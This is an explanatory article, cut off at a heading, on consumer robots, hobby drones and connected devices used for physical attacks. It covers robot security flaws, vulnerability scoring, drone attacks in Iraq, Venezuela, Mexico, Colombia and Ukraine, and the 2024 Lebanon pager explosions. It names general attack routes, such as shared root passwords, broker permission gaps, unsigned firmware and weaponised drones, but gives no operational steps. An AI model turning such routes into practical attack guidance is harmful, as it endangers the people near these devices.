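# Consumer robots, hobby drones and connected devices as means of physical attack: the public cases and the safeguards

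## How an ordinary robot can become a means of harm

Anyone can now order a robot vacuum cleaner, a self-driving lawnmower, a camera drone, a four-legged "robot dog" or a small humanoid, and most of these machines connect to a phone and to their maker's servers. A *commodity robot* is any robot or drone that the public or an ordinary business can buy. *Hacking Robots Before Skynet* (Cerrudo and Apa, 2017), an early study of robot security across several makers, described robots as "computers with arms, legs, or wheels". A flaw that may expose files on an office computer may, in a robot, let a stranger move a heavy object near a person.

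### Three routes to harm

Repurposing means that the person who owns or controls a device uses it as a weapon. This requires no hacking. For example, Islamic State fighters dropped small munitions from hobby drones around Mosul in 2016 and 2017.

A robot is compromised when someone gains control of it without the owner's permission. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) describes a staged case in which a security researcher steered a bladed mower onto the reporter's chest from far away.

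Supply-chain tampering alters a device or its software before the buyer receives it. The pagers that exploded across Lebanon in September 2024 already contained explosives when their users first switched them on.

Defences against one route often do nothing against another. A strong password does not stop an owner from misusing a drone, and installing every update does not protect a buyer whose device was altered before it arrived. Most of the technical safeguards that security researchers recommend address compromise, so that route needs the longest explanation.

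### How a connected robot works

A robot's sensors (cameras, bump switches, wheel counters, satellite positioning) feed a small on-board computer that decides what to do and sends power to the motors. This loop has to run fast. Walking and gripping often depend on control cycles shorter than ten milliseconds, according to *SoK*, a survey of research on humanoid security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025). Slower jobs, such as collecting usage data and distributing new software, can run on remote servers.

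Firmware is the built-in software that runs a device's hardware. Anyone with root access, meaning full control over the device's operating system, can usually read its stored passwords, replace programs and switch off limits that exist only in software.

A buyer typically sets up the robot with a phone app, which connects to it over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and gives it the name and password of the home Wi-Fi network. After setup, many robots receive the app's commands through a server run by the maker, called a message broker. The broker has a separate address for each robot, and its security depends on checking that an account can send commands only to the robots it owns. If the broker skips that check, or if every robot has the same password, one credential can give access to many robots at once, which is known as fleet access. According to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to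 robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026), the mowers in Hollister's test had both a shared root password and weakly protected messaging.

Makers also send new firmware over the network. They can sign each update with a secret key, so that the robot rejects any file without a valid cryptographic signature. A plain checksum catches accidental damage in transit but is much weaker against tampering, because anyone who alters the file can compute a new checksum to match. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), a review by the security firm where Cerrudo and Apa worked, reported a window-cleaning robot that accepted new firmware without any cryptographic check. Even a valid signature shows only that the file was signed with the maker's key. If someone has stolen that key or altered the software before signing, the robot will accept the update as genuine.

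An owner can see only the robot's movements and buttons, the app and the home network. The owner can choose a strong Wi-Fi password or, on some models, keep the robot offline and lose some features. Only the maker controls the broker's permissions, the credentials built into the firmware, the signing keys and the timing of updates, so the owner cannot fix a fault in the broker by changing a setting in the app.

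### What must hold before anyone gets hurt

Reports of "hacked robots" tend to describe several steps that must happen in sequence as if they were one event. A compromise can injure someone only if five conditions hold at the same moment.

1. The attacker has access, whether by standing within radio range, joining the local network or going through the maker's servers.
2. That access extends to the control of motion.
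3. The machine is physically able to injure.
4. A person is within its reach.
5. No safeguard intervenes in time.

Injury can therefore be no more likely than the least likely of the five. Published research is mostly about access and less often about motion, and many real flaws do not let an attacker move the robot. Fortune (2017) reported IOActive's finding that attackers could use the home robots Pepper and NAO to record sound and video and secretly send them out. This is a serious invasion of privacy but causes no physical injury. By contrast, the same researchers said of industrial arms that, even at low speed, "their force is more than sufficient to cause a skull fracture".

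A robot's ability to injure depends on its mass, speed, blades, grip and height, and on what the person is relying on it to do. A window-cleaning robot that loses suction can fall. A powered exoskeleton, which straps to the body and assists the wearer's movements, always has a person within reach.

Safeguards differ in how much they depend on software that an attacker may already control. A bump sensor that reports to the main computer is only as trustworthy as that computer, whereas an emergency stop on its own circuit cuts the motors whatever the software commands. But someone must be close enough to press it, and the researcher in Hollister's test was too far away. Automatic detection can also come too late to prevent a fall, which leaves the alarm useful only to investigators. Surve and colleagues point out that a delay of a few seconds, tolerable in an office network, is far too long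 for a machine whose control loop runs in milliseconds.

A stranger who gained full control of a robot vacuum and a bladed mower through the same flaw in the broker could do more harm with the mower. The vacuum weighs a few kilograms, moves slowly on a hard floor and has soft brushes. The stranger could look through its camera, make noise, bump into ankles and perhaps leave it where someone may trip over it. The mower in Hollister's account weighs 200 pounds, can climb onto a person who is lying down, and has cutting blades underneath. Only the third condition differs between the two cases, so a buyer cannot judge the danger from a description of the software flaw alone.

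### CVE numbers and severity scores

Security researchers have a standard way to describe software flaws, but it largely leaves out that difference. When someone discloses a vulnerability, it may receive a public identifier called a CVE number. The CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that the catalogue holds one record for each vulnerability, so that specialists know they are discussing the same issue. A CVE number is not evidence that anyone has used the flaw in an attack. A product with no CVE numbers may still have flaws, because a maker or researcher has to report a flaw before it can get a number.

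Many records also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and 9.0 or more as critical. In version 3 the score starts from two quantities. Exploitability multiplies four ratings: how remotely an attacker can work, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to take part. Impact combines the loss of confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*), which stand for secrets leaking, data or commands being open to alteration, and the system ceasing to work:

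*Impact* = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, applied this calculation to a line of small educational robots whose joints outsiders could control without logging in. No confidential data leaks, so *C* is 0, while *I* and *A* take the top value of 0.56. Impact is 5.18 and exploitability is 3.89. Their sum rounds up to 9.1, a critical rating that does not take the robot's weight or strength into account.

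Their alternative, the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), adds a safety term, 1.2 × *H*, inside the bracket. *H* is 0 if the flaw has no known effect on safety, 0.15 if it could damage the surroundings and 0.35 if it could hurt people. In the basic version of the formula, a risk to the surroundings adds about 1.2 points and a risk to people about 2.7, up to the maximum score of 10. RVSS also separates robots in public places from those behind closed doors, and it raises the score of old flaws to penalise makers who leave them unrepaired.

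In the worked examples, the educational robot's score drops from 9.1 to 7.7. A more realistic judgement of access lowered it to 6.6, because these robots usually sit on a home network and need an add-on for wireless control. The safety term, which can only raise a score, then brought it up to 7.7. A flaw in a telepresence robot, a screen on a slow wheeled base, goes from 8.8 to 10, although Mayoral Vilches and colleagues thought the machine posed little danger. A flaw in a line of industrial arms scores 10 under both systems. Because the new system gives the slow telepresence robot and the powerful arms the same score, it has not solved the ranking problem. The scorers had also designed the system, and they worked for two firms that sell robot security services. Still, their basic objection to CVSS version 3 holds, because it has no term for bodily harm.

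Version 4 of CVSS addresses part of the objection. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the official specification from the non-profit body that owns the standard, lets a supplier attach an optional Safety label, but the label does not change the score. The organisation that uses the product can calculate its own "environmental" score, in which a safety value does count. The value applies if a predictable result of the attack is a major injury, or worse, to at least one person. This is workable for a factory with a security team, but a household with a robot mower will not calculate an environmental score.

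The published figure is therefore likely to be the base score. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a guide from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, says that the database supplies only base scores and warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs the database, announced in April that it would no longer analyse every entry or routinely add its own score where the submitter had already supplied one. Fewer scores are therefore independently checked. A "critical" rating on a consumer robot means that strangers can easily get in and do a lot to the system. It does not show whether they can do much to a person, which the five conditions help to assess.

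### Four grades of evidence

The public evidence on these devices varies a great deal in strength, and it falls into four grades.

The strongest evidence that a device can injure people is an attack in which someone used it with hostile intent and a person was hurt or died. Attacks with weaponised hobby drones and the Lebanese pagers belong in this category. A hostile takeover that injures no one is also a real attack, but it doesn't prove that the machine can injure people.

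A staged demonstration comes next. The researcher takes over a real machine and makes it move against a volunteer or a dummy. This can establish access and control of motion, and provide some evidence of the machine's power. It is weaker evidence for the last two conditions, because the organisers put the person in the way and planned how to stop the machine.

Below that is a flaw that researchers demonstrate on their own devices, where nobody is in danger and the machine may not move. Such a demonstration can prove that an attacker could gain access to those devices. It is often reasonable to conclude that every unit of the same model has the flaw, particularly if all units share a password, but that conclusion is an inference.

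The weakest grade of evidence is inference from a machine's design or from flaws in similar products. Surve and colleagues use it when they write that the software framework in Unitree's humanoids "theoretically exposes" the robots to known kinds of attack. They also reported in 2025 that no major public cyberattack on a humanoid had yet occurred. Inference helps engineers find problems before anyone gets hurt, but it is not evidence that harm has occurred.

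Industrial accidents fall outside all four grades because they involve no attacker. According to *Robot hazards* (2018), an industrial robot first killed a person in 1979, when an arm struck Robert Williams in a Ford casting plant in Michigan. Writers on robot hacking nevertheless often cite such deaths, particularly one at the Ajin USA car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama. Cerrudo and Apa wrote that a robot killed a woman there in 2015. They called the incidents on their list accidents and argued that attackers could cause similar ones. IOActive repeated the example, with the same date, in 2026.

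The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Decision and Order* records that a robot struck Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, on 18 June 2016 and that she died the next day. She had gone into a robot enclosure with supervisors and colleagues to deal with a sensor fault. Opening the enclosure's rear gate cuts off the robots, and the company's rules required everyone who entered to hang a personal lock on the gate so that it could not close. Nobody did so that day, and a robot started up and crushed her against another machine.

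The official accounts give no indication of an intruder or a software attack. Managers had received written warnings about skipped locks since 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* reports that Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful safety violation and paid a $500,000 fine and $1 million in restitution. The death is good evidence for the third of the five conditions, that an industrial arm can kill, but it is no evidence about the other four in an attack. It is also relevant to safeguards, because Ajin admitted in its plea agreement that the machinery could not have started while Elsea was inside if the workers had followed the lockout procedure.

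## Hobby drones used as weapons, from Mosul and Caracas to Colombia

Most of the deliberate harm on public record involving commodity robots was done with hobby drones. The attacker usually owns the drone, so two of the five conditions for injury, access and control of motion, are already met before take-off.

Scholars were slow to notice how far the practice had spread. Eurasia Review's *Off The Shelf*, a study of armed groups' drones, argues that earlier work either neglected commercial drones or lumped them in with military ones. A count of groups using military-grade drones would have included only Hezbollah, Hamas and Yemen's Houthis, all backed by Iran.

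### The Islamic State around Mosul, 2016 and 2017

In early October 2016 Kurdish fighters brought down a small drone near Mosul, in northern Iraq. It then exploded, killing two of them and wounding two French special forces soldiers. Later that month Iraqi troops began the battle to retake the city from the Islamic State. The group had been using off-the-shelf drones for scouting and filming, but over the winter it began using them to drop small munitions on soldiers, vehicles and retaken neighbourhoods. In January 2017 it announced a dedicated drone unit. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, later described a day when Iraqi forces faced about 70 drones and their advance nearly stopped.

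The Islamic State's responsibility is undisputed because it filmed its drone attacks and published the footage. The number of casualties is much less certain. The group claimed to have killed or wounded 39 Iraqi soldiers in one week in early 2017, but it had good reason to exaggerate and showed only the attacks that hit their targets.

The US-led coalition responded with jamming equipment and air strikes on workshops and drone specialists. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, added much of Iraq and Syria to its geofenced areas. Attacks dwindled as the Islamic State lost Mosul in July 2017 and then most of its other territory, so it is hard to credit any one countermeasure.

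### Caracas, August 2018

Two drones exploded near President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on 4 August 2018 while he was speaking at a military parade in Caracas. Live television showed ranks of soldiers scattering. Maduro was unhurt, and the government reported seven injured soldiers. The interior minister identified the drones as a commercial DJI model.

Maduro blamed opposition politicians and the outgoing president of Colombia, Juan Manuel Santos, who denied any part in it. A little-known group calling itself the Soldiers in T-shirts claimed responsibility. The investigative group Bellingcat concluded that the videos were consistent with a drone attack, and in 2019 a man who said he had helped to organise it gave CNN an account with footage. Some firefighters at the scene had told reporters that a gas cylinder had exploded in a flat, and government critics had suspected a staged event,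 but the later evidence makes both explanations unlikely. Who ordered or paid for the attack is still in dispute.

The opposition bore most of the consequences. Security services arrested the legislator Juan Requesens and the city councillor Fernando Albán, among others. Albán died in custody that October. Officials called it a suicide, but a court later convicted two intelligence officers over his death. In 2022 another court convicted 17 people of taking part in the attack and sentenced Requesens to eight years in prison.

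### Baghdad, November 2021

In the early hours of 7 November 2021, drones attacked the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, in Baghdad's fortified Green Zone. The Interior Ministry initially said that guards had shot down two of three drones. The attack injured at least six of his bodyguards. Al-Kadhimi appeared on television soon afterwards without serious injury.

No group claimed responsibility. Suspicion fell on militias close to Iran. Their political allies had lost seats in an election the month before, and their supporters had clashed with police two days earlier. Militia leaders denied involvement, and some suggested that the prime minister's own circle had staged the attack. An official inquiry presented its first findings at the end of the month without naming a culprit.

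The Baghdad attack is also a weaker example of repurposing hobby drones than the Caracas attack. Iraqi security officials told journalists that the drones were Iranian-made. If so, the attackers may have used equipment that a state supplied to its allies rather than drones bought in a shop.

### Mexico

Mexican criminal groups have used drones mostly against each other, the security forces and the villages between rival groups. In April 2021 drones injured two police officers in Aguililla, Michoacán. Officials blamed the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, which was fighting local rivals in the state. The Defence Ministry counted 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in roughly the first eight months of 2023. In August 2024 the army acknowledged for the first time that cartel drones had killed some of its soldiers.

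The civilian toll is harder to establish. After gunmen and drones attacked a mountain community in Guerrero in January 2024, local activists reported about 30 deaths, while prosecutors reported finding five bodies. Neither figure separates deaths caused by drones from those caused by gunfire. The attacks later reached the large city of Tijuana, where drones damaged vehicles at a state prosecutors' building in October 2025 but hurt nobody. The army has responded with anti-drone equipment, but it has nothing similar to protect most of the villages.

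### Colombia: counting the attacks

Colombia has the most detailed record. Its armed groups compete for profits from drugs and illegal mining. They include the National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla force, and factions of the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) that rejected the 2016 peace agreement. *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a paper by the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS), traces the use of explosive drones in Colombia to Tumaco, near the border with Ecuador. Residents saw drones monitoring coca crops in 2018, and in 2019 the military stopped two that carried explosives. *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, dates the first attacks to 2018.

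Several counts cover the years since then, and they disagree. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) compares the Defence Ministry's figures with those of Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), which monitors political violence worldwide. Both rise steeply from almost nothing in 2023, but the ministry's figure for 2025 is more than twice ACLED's.

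RFI's *Drones* (2026) gives the ministry's total for 2025 as 8,395 attacks, with 20 people dead and almost 300 injured. Al Jazeera's *'Hear them before I see them'* reports that only 333 of these, about 4%, were "effective", meaning that they struck their target. Latin America Reports' *Colombia’s top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones* defines the 333 as attacks that hit a target or caused damage. The other 8,062 presumably include drones that missed or that troops drove off, so the larger total depends heavily on what soldiers choose to report as an attack.

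There are three main counts of drone attacks in Colombia for 2026. The United Nations briefing *Ataques con Sistemas Aéreos No Tripulados (UAS) con Artefactos Explosivos en Colombia* (2026) lists 121 attacks from January to May. The Ideas for Peace Foundation, a Colombian think tank, told the Associated Press that there were 323 from January to September, 95% more than in the same months of 2025. Zócalo's *Aumentan ataques con drones bomba en Colombia* (2026) reports 358 between January and November. Sky News Arabia's *تصاعد "حرب المسيّرات" بين الجيش الكولومبي وعصابات المخدرات* (2026) attributes that figure to a Defence Ministry document.

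| Period | Defence Ministry | ACLED | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 1 | |
| 2024 | 61 | 38 | |
| 2025 | 333 | 149 | |
| January–May 2026 | | | 121 (United Nations) |
| January–September 2026 | | | 323 (Ideas for Peace Foundation) |
| January–November 2026 | 358 | | |

The figures in the table do not form a single series. Rodríguez Sánchez (2026), in *318 ataques con drones contra la Fuerza Pública en 2026*, reports that the same think tank counted 318 attacks on the security forces between January and early October. That is nearly all of the 323 attacks in its total, whereas soldiers and police were the target in only 60% of the attacks in the UN briefing. The think tank's total therefore probably leaves out many attacks on homes, schools and rival groups.

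The rate of growth is just as uncertain. If the ministry's 358 runs to mid-November and counts only effective attacks, 2026 is on course for about 415, a quarter more than 2025. The UN briefing puts the rise for the first five months at 146%, and Zócalo reports a 140% rise for 7 August to 11 November. These percentages cannot all describe the same kind of event. But the counts all show attacks increasing, with a jump between 2023 and 2025 too large to be explained by better record-keeping alone.

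The latest reports suggest that attacks are still becoming more frequent. Semana's *Más de 120 ataques con drones con explosivos ha recibido el Ejército* (2026) reports more than 120 attacks on the army alone in the three months to the start of December. El Espectador's *Colombia podría registrar hasta 140 ataques con drones* (2026) gives an average of one attack every 20 hours and cites a non-governmental organisation's forecast of up to 140 in the following three months. At the average rate, there would be about 108 attacks in three months.

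### Who was hit

The 121 attacks in the UN briefing killed 21 people, including minors, and injured 145. That is one more death in five months than the ministry reported for all of 2025. The number of attacks rose every month, from 13 in January to 32 in May. More than half took place in two departments, Cauca in the south-west and Norte de Santander on the Venezuelan border.

B.T.'s *Guerillaer i Colombia mere end fordobler droneangreb i 2026* (2026) and Confirmado's *Los ataques con drones han aumentado un 146 % en Colombia* (2026) report the same totals from Colombia's human rights ombudswoman, Iris Marín, and her office. They probably share a source, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

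Soldiers made up 59% of the people affected, police officers 9% and civilians 32%. Yet only 17 of the 121 attacks, or 14%, were aimed at homes or schools. Some of the 22 attacks in the category "other" may also have been aimed at civilians, but some of the civilians affected must have been near a military or police target. In November 2026, for example, an attack on police in the city of Cúcuta wounded three civilians, one of them a baby, according to the Associated Press.

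Several of the worst incidents for civilians happened during fighting between armed groups or in places they contest. UNMAS lists an attack in Tibú on 20 July 2025, during fighting between two groups, that killed a child and injured 11 other civilians. In October 2025, another attack injured eight pupils aged 11 to 13 and four other civilians in El Plateado, Cauca. An attack in Suárez, also in Cauca, seriously injured six children and an adult on 1 June 2026, according to Latin America Reports. The authorities blamed a FARC faction called Jaime Martínez.

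Some attacks have killed several soldiers at once. President Gustavo Petro reported four dead and 13 wounded in an attack on an army training base in Aguachica in December 2025, while Colombia One reported six soldiers killed. In November 2026, drones killed four members of a patrol in Tibú and wounded five. At the end of that month, according to military sources cited by Semana, ELN fighters attacked the San Lucas base in southern Bolívar for about six hours and killed three soldiers.

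In the deadliest incident that officials have linked to a drone, a police helicopter went down on 21 August 2025 during an operation against drug crops, killing 13 officers and injuring three. UNMAS says either a drone or mines laid around an improvised landing site may have caused it, so any count of drone deaths that includes the 13 officers needs to mark them as disputed.

UNMAS also attributes to drones a rise in military casualties from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025. The ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023, so this cannot be right, and the figures probably cover casualties from every cause. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2025) counted 137 people killed or injured by launched explosives in the first five months of 2025, but that figure combines casualties from drones with those from improvised launchers on the ground.

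UNMAS found no state statistics on civilian deaths and injuries from armed drones, so it relied on media reports and open-source monitoring. Casualty figures would also leave out the fear that drones cause. In Catatumbo, part of Norte de Santander, a mother told Al Jazeera that her five-year-old son runs to the toilet when he hears a drone, because it is the only concrete room in their wooden house. Residents cannot reliably tell a surveillance drone from an armed one.

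### How the Colombian state responded

Colombia's government tried regulation first. In July 2025 three ministries proposed a law that would require drone users to register, obtain certification and use remote identification, and would make arming a drone with explosives a specific crime. The ministries had marked the bill as urgent, but the Senate was still considering it that October. The existing rules required no authorisation for drones between 250 grams and 25 kilograms, a range that covers nearly every hobby model.

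Such a law would mostly record people who pose no threat. UNMAS cites civil aviation data showing that registered drones rose from 55 in 2022 to 7,291 in 2025, during a boom in filming, farming and surveying. Armed groups can also buy drones on the black market or make their own. In late November 2026, police in the city of Pasto seized three 3D printers at what they described as a drone and explosives factory, and arrested five suspected members of the largest FARC faction. Import controls had evidently had some effect. Camilo Mendoza, a retired air force major, told the Associated Press that armed groups had begun to make drones as legal imports became more difficult.

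The second response was military. In October 2025 the army announced its first drone battalion, with nearly 250 specialists and jamming equipment, which can also disrupt nearby civilian communications. After the Aguachica attack, Petro ordered the immediate purchase of anti-drone systems for 1 trillion pesos.

A much larger plan, the National Anti-Drone Shield, was to provide detectors and other defences across the country. By March 2026 the government had invited 117 companies from 27 countries to bid. UNMAS put the cost at $1.69 billion and the Associated Press at $1.8 billion. Gutiérrez Restrepo (2026), in *El escudo antidrones que no llegó y una amenaza que sigue creciendo*, gives it as 6.2 trillion pesos and reports that experts did not think it would be enough. Petro's successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, dropped the project as neither financially nor technically viable, and the new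 defence minister, Jorge Eduardo Mora, said that it had "no structured project, no secured funding". That is a political opponent's view, but Petro's government did leave office in August with no shield in place.

De la Espriella calls the increase in attacks retaliation for his crackdown on armed groups. This may explain some of the rise since August, and one attack on police in Pasto came on the day of his inauguration. It cannot explain the increase earlier in the year, under Petro. UNMAS links the growth in 2024 to the suspension of a ceasefire that March, and argues that the groups mainly want to control smuggling and mining corridors, not defeat the army.

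Very little of this spending reaches villages. UNMAS writes that in many areas the only defence is to recognise the buzzing and run. At the launch of its paper, the ombudswoman's office asked for better marking and protection of schools, according to a statement by UNMAS (2026). Marking may help, but only where attackers want to avoid harming children.

### Greenwood's database and the claimed rise since 2024

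Faine Greenwood, a researcher who specialises in small drones, thinks Colombia is part of a wider change. In *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?*, Greenwood (2026) writes that the deliberate killing of civilians with cheap, short-range drones has become "exponentially more common since early 2024", and attributes this to the spread of techniques between conflicts. Russian and Ukrainian fighters have spent four years publicly posting videos, software and technical advice, and some with combat experience now advise armed groups elsewhere. UNMAS also mentions reports that members of Mexican and Colombian criminal organisations volunteered for Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training.

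Greenwood's public map, *Targeted Small Drone Attacks on Civilians*, collects cases from open sources around the world. It classifies each case by drone type and by how certain the identification is, from "confirmed" to "possible", and flags attacks on aid and healthcare. The data are free to download, so other researchers can check individual cases. According to the page, the map is incomplete and nobody has fully validated the incidents.

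The catalogue's entries are selected examples, so adding them up gives neither a worldwide total nor a dependable growth rate, which weakens the claim of a steep rise. Greenwood began the catalogue only recently, and last month's videos are easier to find than those from 2019. The starting date is also unclear, because the map's text gives 2018 and its short description gives 2022. The number of entries could be rising partly because people are filming more and searching more carefully.

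Other evidence supports the claim for some places. ACLED's count for Colombia, which does not depend on Greenwood's searches, rose from 1 in 2023 to 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. Mexico fits less well, since most of the recorded growth there came before 2024. There is good evidence of an increase across several conflicts, but not enough to justify "exponentially".

### Armed groups and armies

Greenwood's map includes attacks by armies, such as Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Ukrainian city of Kherson. The difference between armies and other attackers matters for policy, because an army can order drones from a factory under contract, and no rule for shops or hobbyists will stop it.

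*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, a research note in the journal *Perspectives on Terrorism*, gives the largest count of armed groups' drone attacks, with 1,122 incidents between 2006 and 2023, from Mexico and Ecuador to the Middle East. The same caution applies to this figure because it covers armed drones of every kind, not just repurposed hobby drones.

Drone Wars UK's *Death on Delivery* found that the much larger military drones that states buy from each other killed more than 943 civilians in at least 50 incidents in six African countries between November 2021 and November 2024. That is about 19 deaths per incident, compared with one death for every six attacks in the Colombian figures for early 2026. The comparison is rough because the African study selected incidents in which civilians died, but it shows that a single total for "drone deaths" covering both kinds of drone would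 be very misleading.

Some cases fall between the categories. UNMAS notes that in Haiti, an operation organised by the interim prime minister's office used weaponised drones against gangs in Port-au-Prince. The operator was the state, though the drones may have resembled those of an armed group.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

A strike in Ukraine raises a question about drone parts rather than whole drones. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), summarising an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that operators sent the drone towards the station and software chose the target on the final stretch. Ukrainian officials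 and specialists who examined the wreckage believe the software was targeting propane tanks. The drone missed them and exploded nearby.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system. Russia has not acknowledged the incident. The evidence for autonomy is an onboard computer, the lack of antennas for remote control, and files that showed which objects the software had learned to recognise. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, writes that officials recovered the computer from the debris of this drone, whereas The Insider refers to computers from the wreckage of other Russian drones.

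Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin, a small computer for robotics and machine vision that costs several hundred dollars. It described these modules as "consumer-grade products sold to students, developers, and startups". The company does not sell them in Russia, but it said resellers offer them widely and it cannot track them after sale. Ukrainian military intelligence reported the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that date its manufacture to March 2025, after Western countries restricted exports to Russia.

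The Zaporizhzhia drone is relevant to commodity robots because the computer that lets a delivery robot recognise a kerb can also help a weapon recognise a fuel tank. Limits built into finished drones do not apply to a part that a buyer installs in something else, and export controls depend on knowing the final buyer. But the drone was built as a munition, not converted from a hobby drone, and a state's armed forces used it in a war. The strike should therefore be treated as evidence on the trade in components and left out of any count of misused consumer products.

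### Do cheap drones make assassination easy?

Maduro and al-Kadhimi both survived the two best-known attempts to kill a leader with drones, and those injured were soldiers and guards. These outcomes do not support the warning commentators made after Caracas that anyone with a few thousand dollars could now kill a president. They show that killing a target with a permanent security detail this way is not easy. But two cases are too few to establish that such attacks will keep failing, and plots that police broke up early may never become public.

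One prominent drone attack did succeed. In January 2019 a Houthi drone struck a military parade at al-Anad air base in Yemen and fatally wounded the government's head of military intelligence. But the Houthis used a purpose-built military drone of Iranian design, so the case is better evidence about state-supplied weapons than about hobby drones.

Attacks on presidents are the wrong test of how dangerous hobby drones are, because most people have no bodyguards. Drones have killed or wounded soldiers on patrol, police officers at their stations, families at home and children near their schools. In most of these attacks the operators seem to have targeted a place or people in a particular uniform, not a named person, so hitting somebody else there still served their purpose. The Colombian ministry puts the success rate at about 4%, but with 8,395 attempts that is still almost one effective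 attack a day.

Buying the drone was also easier than turning it into a weapon. UNMAS attributes the spread of armed drones in Colombia partly to expertise with explosives from half a century of war, which former fighters brought to the new factions. These groups have money, territory and years in which to practise. Their record is not evidence that a lone buyer could do the same, or that the price of a drone is what keeps ordinary criminals from carrying out political killings.

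## The exploding pagers of 2024 and tampering before delivery

Unlike the drones, which the attackers controlled, the devices that exploded in Lebanon in September 2024 were carried by their victims. On the afternoon of 17 September, thousands of pagers, small receivers that display text messages, exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. Hundreds of two-way radios exploded the next day, one of them at a crowded funeral for four people killed by the pagers. Most of the devices belonged to people connected with Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed Lebanese movement that is both an armed force and a political party and also runs hospitals and charities. Hezbollah had been exchanging fire with Israel across the border since October 2023.

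### The devices and the companies

The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Gold Apollo denied making them and said it had licensed its name to BAC Consulting, a firm in Budapest. BAC's chief executive described herself as an intermediary, and the Hungarian government said the firm had no factory and the pagers had never been in Hungary. The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence ran BAC and at least two other shell companies to hide its role. Articles of War's *Well, it Depends* (2024), which relies on American press reports, says that Hezbollah ordered 5,000 of the pagers through a further intermediary. Hezbollah's leaders wanted to move away from mobile phones, which they feared Israel was monitoring.

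The radios carried the name of the Japanese maker Icom. Icom had stopped making that model in 2014 and had already warned customers about counterfeits. It concluded that the exploding radios were very unlikely to be its own.

Israel did not comment at first, and its president, Isaac Herzog, denied any involvement. In November, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told his cabinet that he had approved the attack, according to DW's *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah pager attack* (2024). An Israeli official confirmed the remarks, Yosef reports in *Israel’s Netanyahu acknowledges pager attack*. On the second anniversary, Netanyahu posted a video of the explosions with an Arabic message claiming them for Israel, according to the Lebanese news site Saida Online (2026).

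### The dead and injured

Lebanon's health ministry counted 12 people dead and more than 2,750 injured on the first day, and another 30 dead on the second, according to The New Arab. *Lebanon device attacks* (McMillan, 2024) gives a total of 42 deaths and nearly 3,500 injuries. UN statements from the week of the attacks have lower figures because the count was still rising. On 19 September, the UN human rights office reported 32 deaths and about 500 people with severe eye injuries (OHCHR, 2024).

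The first day's dead included two children and two health workers. McMillan writes that one of the children, a girl called Fatima, had just come home from her first day back at school. She was taking her father's pager to him when it exploded. The Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026) published a photograph of Ali Abbas, a 14-year-old survivor who had lost his right eye and some of his fingers two years earlier. Neife Awad, who ran the housekeeping department of a hospital in Beirut's southern suburbs, lost both eyes, according to L'Orient Today's *One year on, scars of the Hezbollah pager attack* (2025).

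The number of civilians among the injured is much less clear. Lebanon's labour minister, a member of Hezbollah, said the attacks had killed or wounded 4,000 civilians, which is more than the health ministry's total for all casualties. An unnamed Hezbollah official told Reuters that injuries had put 1,500 fighters out of action. That would be under half of the injured, although the figure may exclude fighters with lighter wounds.

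### Why this was not a hack

In the first hours after the explosions, a Lebanese security source said that Israel had broken into the devices' communications and made them explode. Many people took this to mean that a hacker could overheat the battery of any phone or pager until it blew up.

Specialists doubted from the start that the batteries alone had caused the explosions. Paul Christensen, who studies lithium battery safety at Newcastle University, told Reuters that a battery that small might burst into flames but was unlikely to cause a deadly explosion. Human Rights Watch (2024) described videos from emergency rooms that showed deep penetrating wounds and other injuries consistent with high explosives. Lebanese authorities soon said the devices had been booby-trapped before they entered the country, according to *UN denounces Lebanon device blasts as violation of international law*,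 an Agence France-Presse report. Former agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later confirmed on American television that they had supplied the devices.

The explosives were in the pagers and radios before Hezbollah received them. An unaltered pager of the same model could not have caused such an explosion. The case belongs under supply-chain tampering, although the term understates what happened because the reported front company supplied the whole product.

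A pager has no blades or motor and weighs very little, so it doesn't meet the third of the five conditions for injury, that the machine is physically able to injure someone. The attackers met that condition by adding explosives. Their success doesn't show that a remote intruder could do anything similar with an ordinary phone, vacuum cleaner or robot.

### Rigged drone goggles, February 2025

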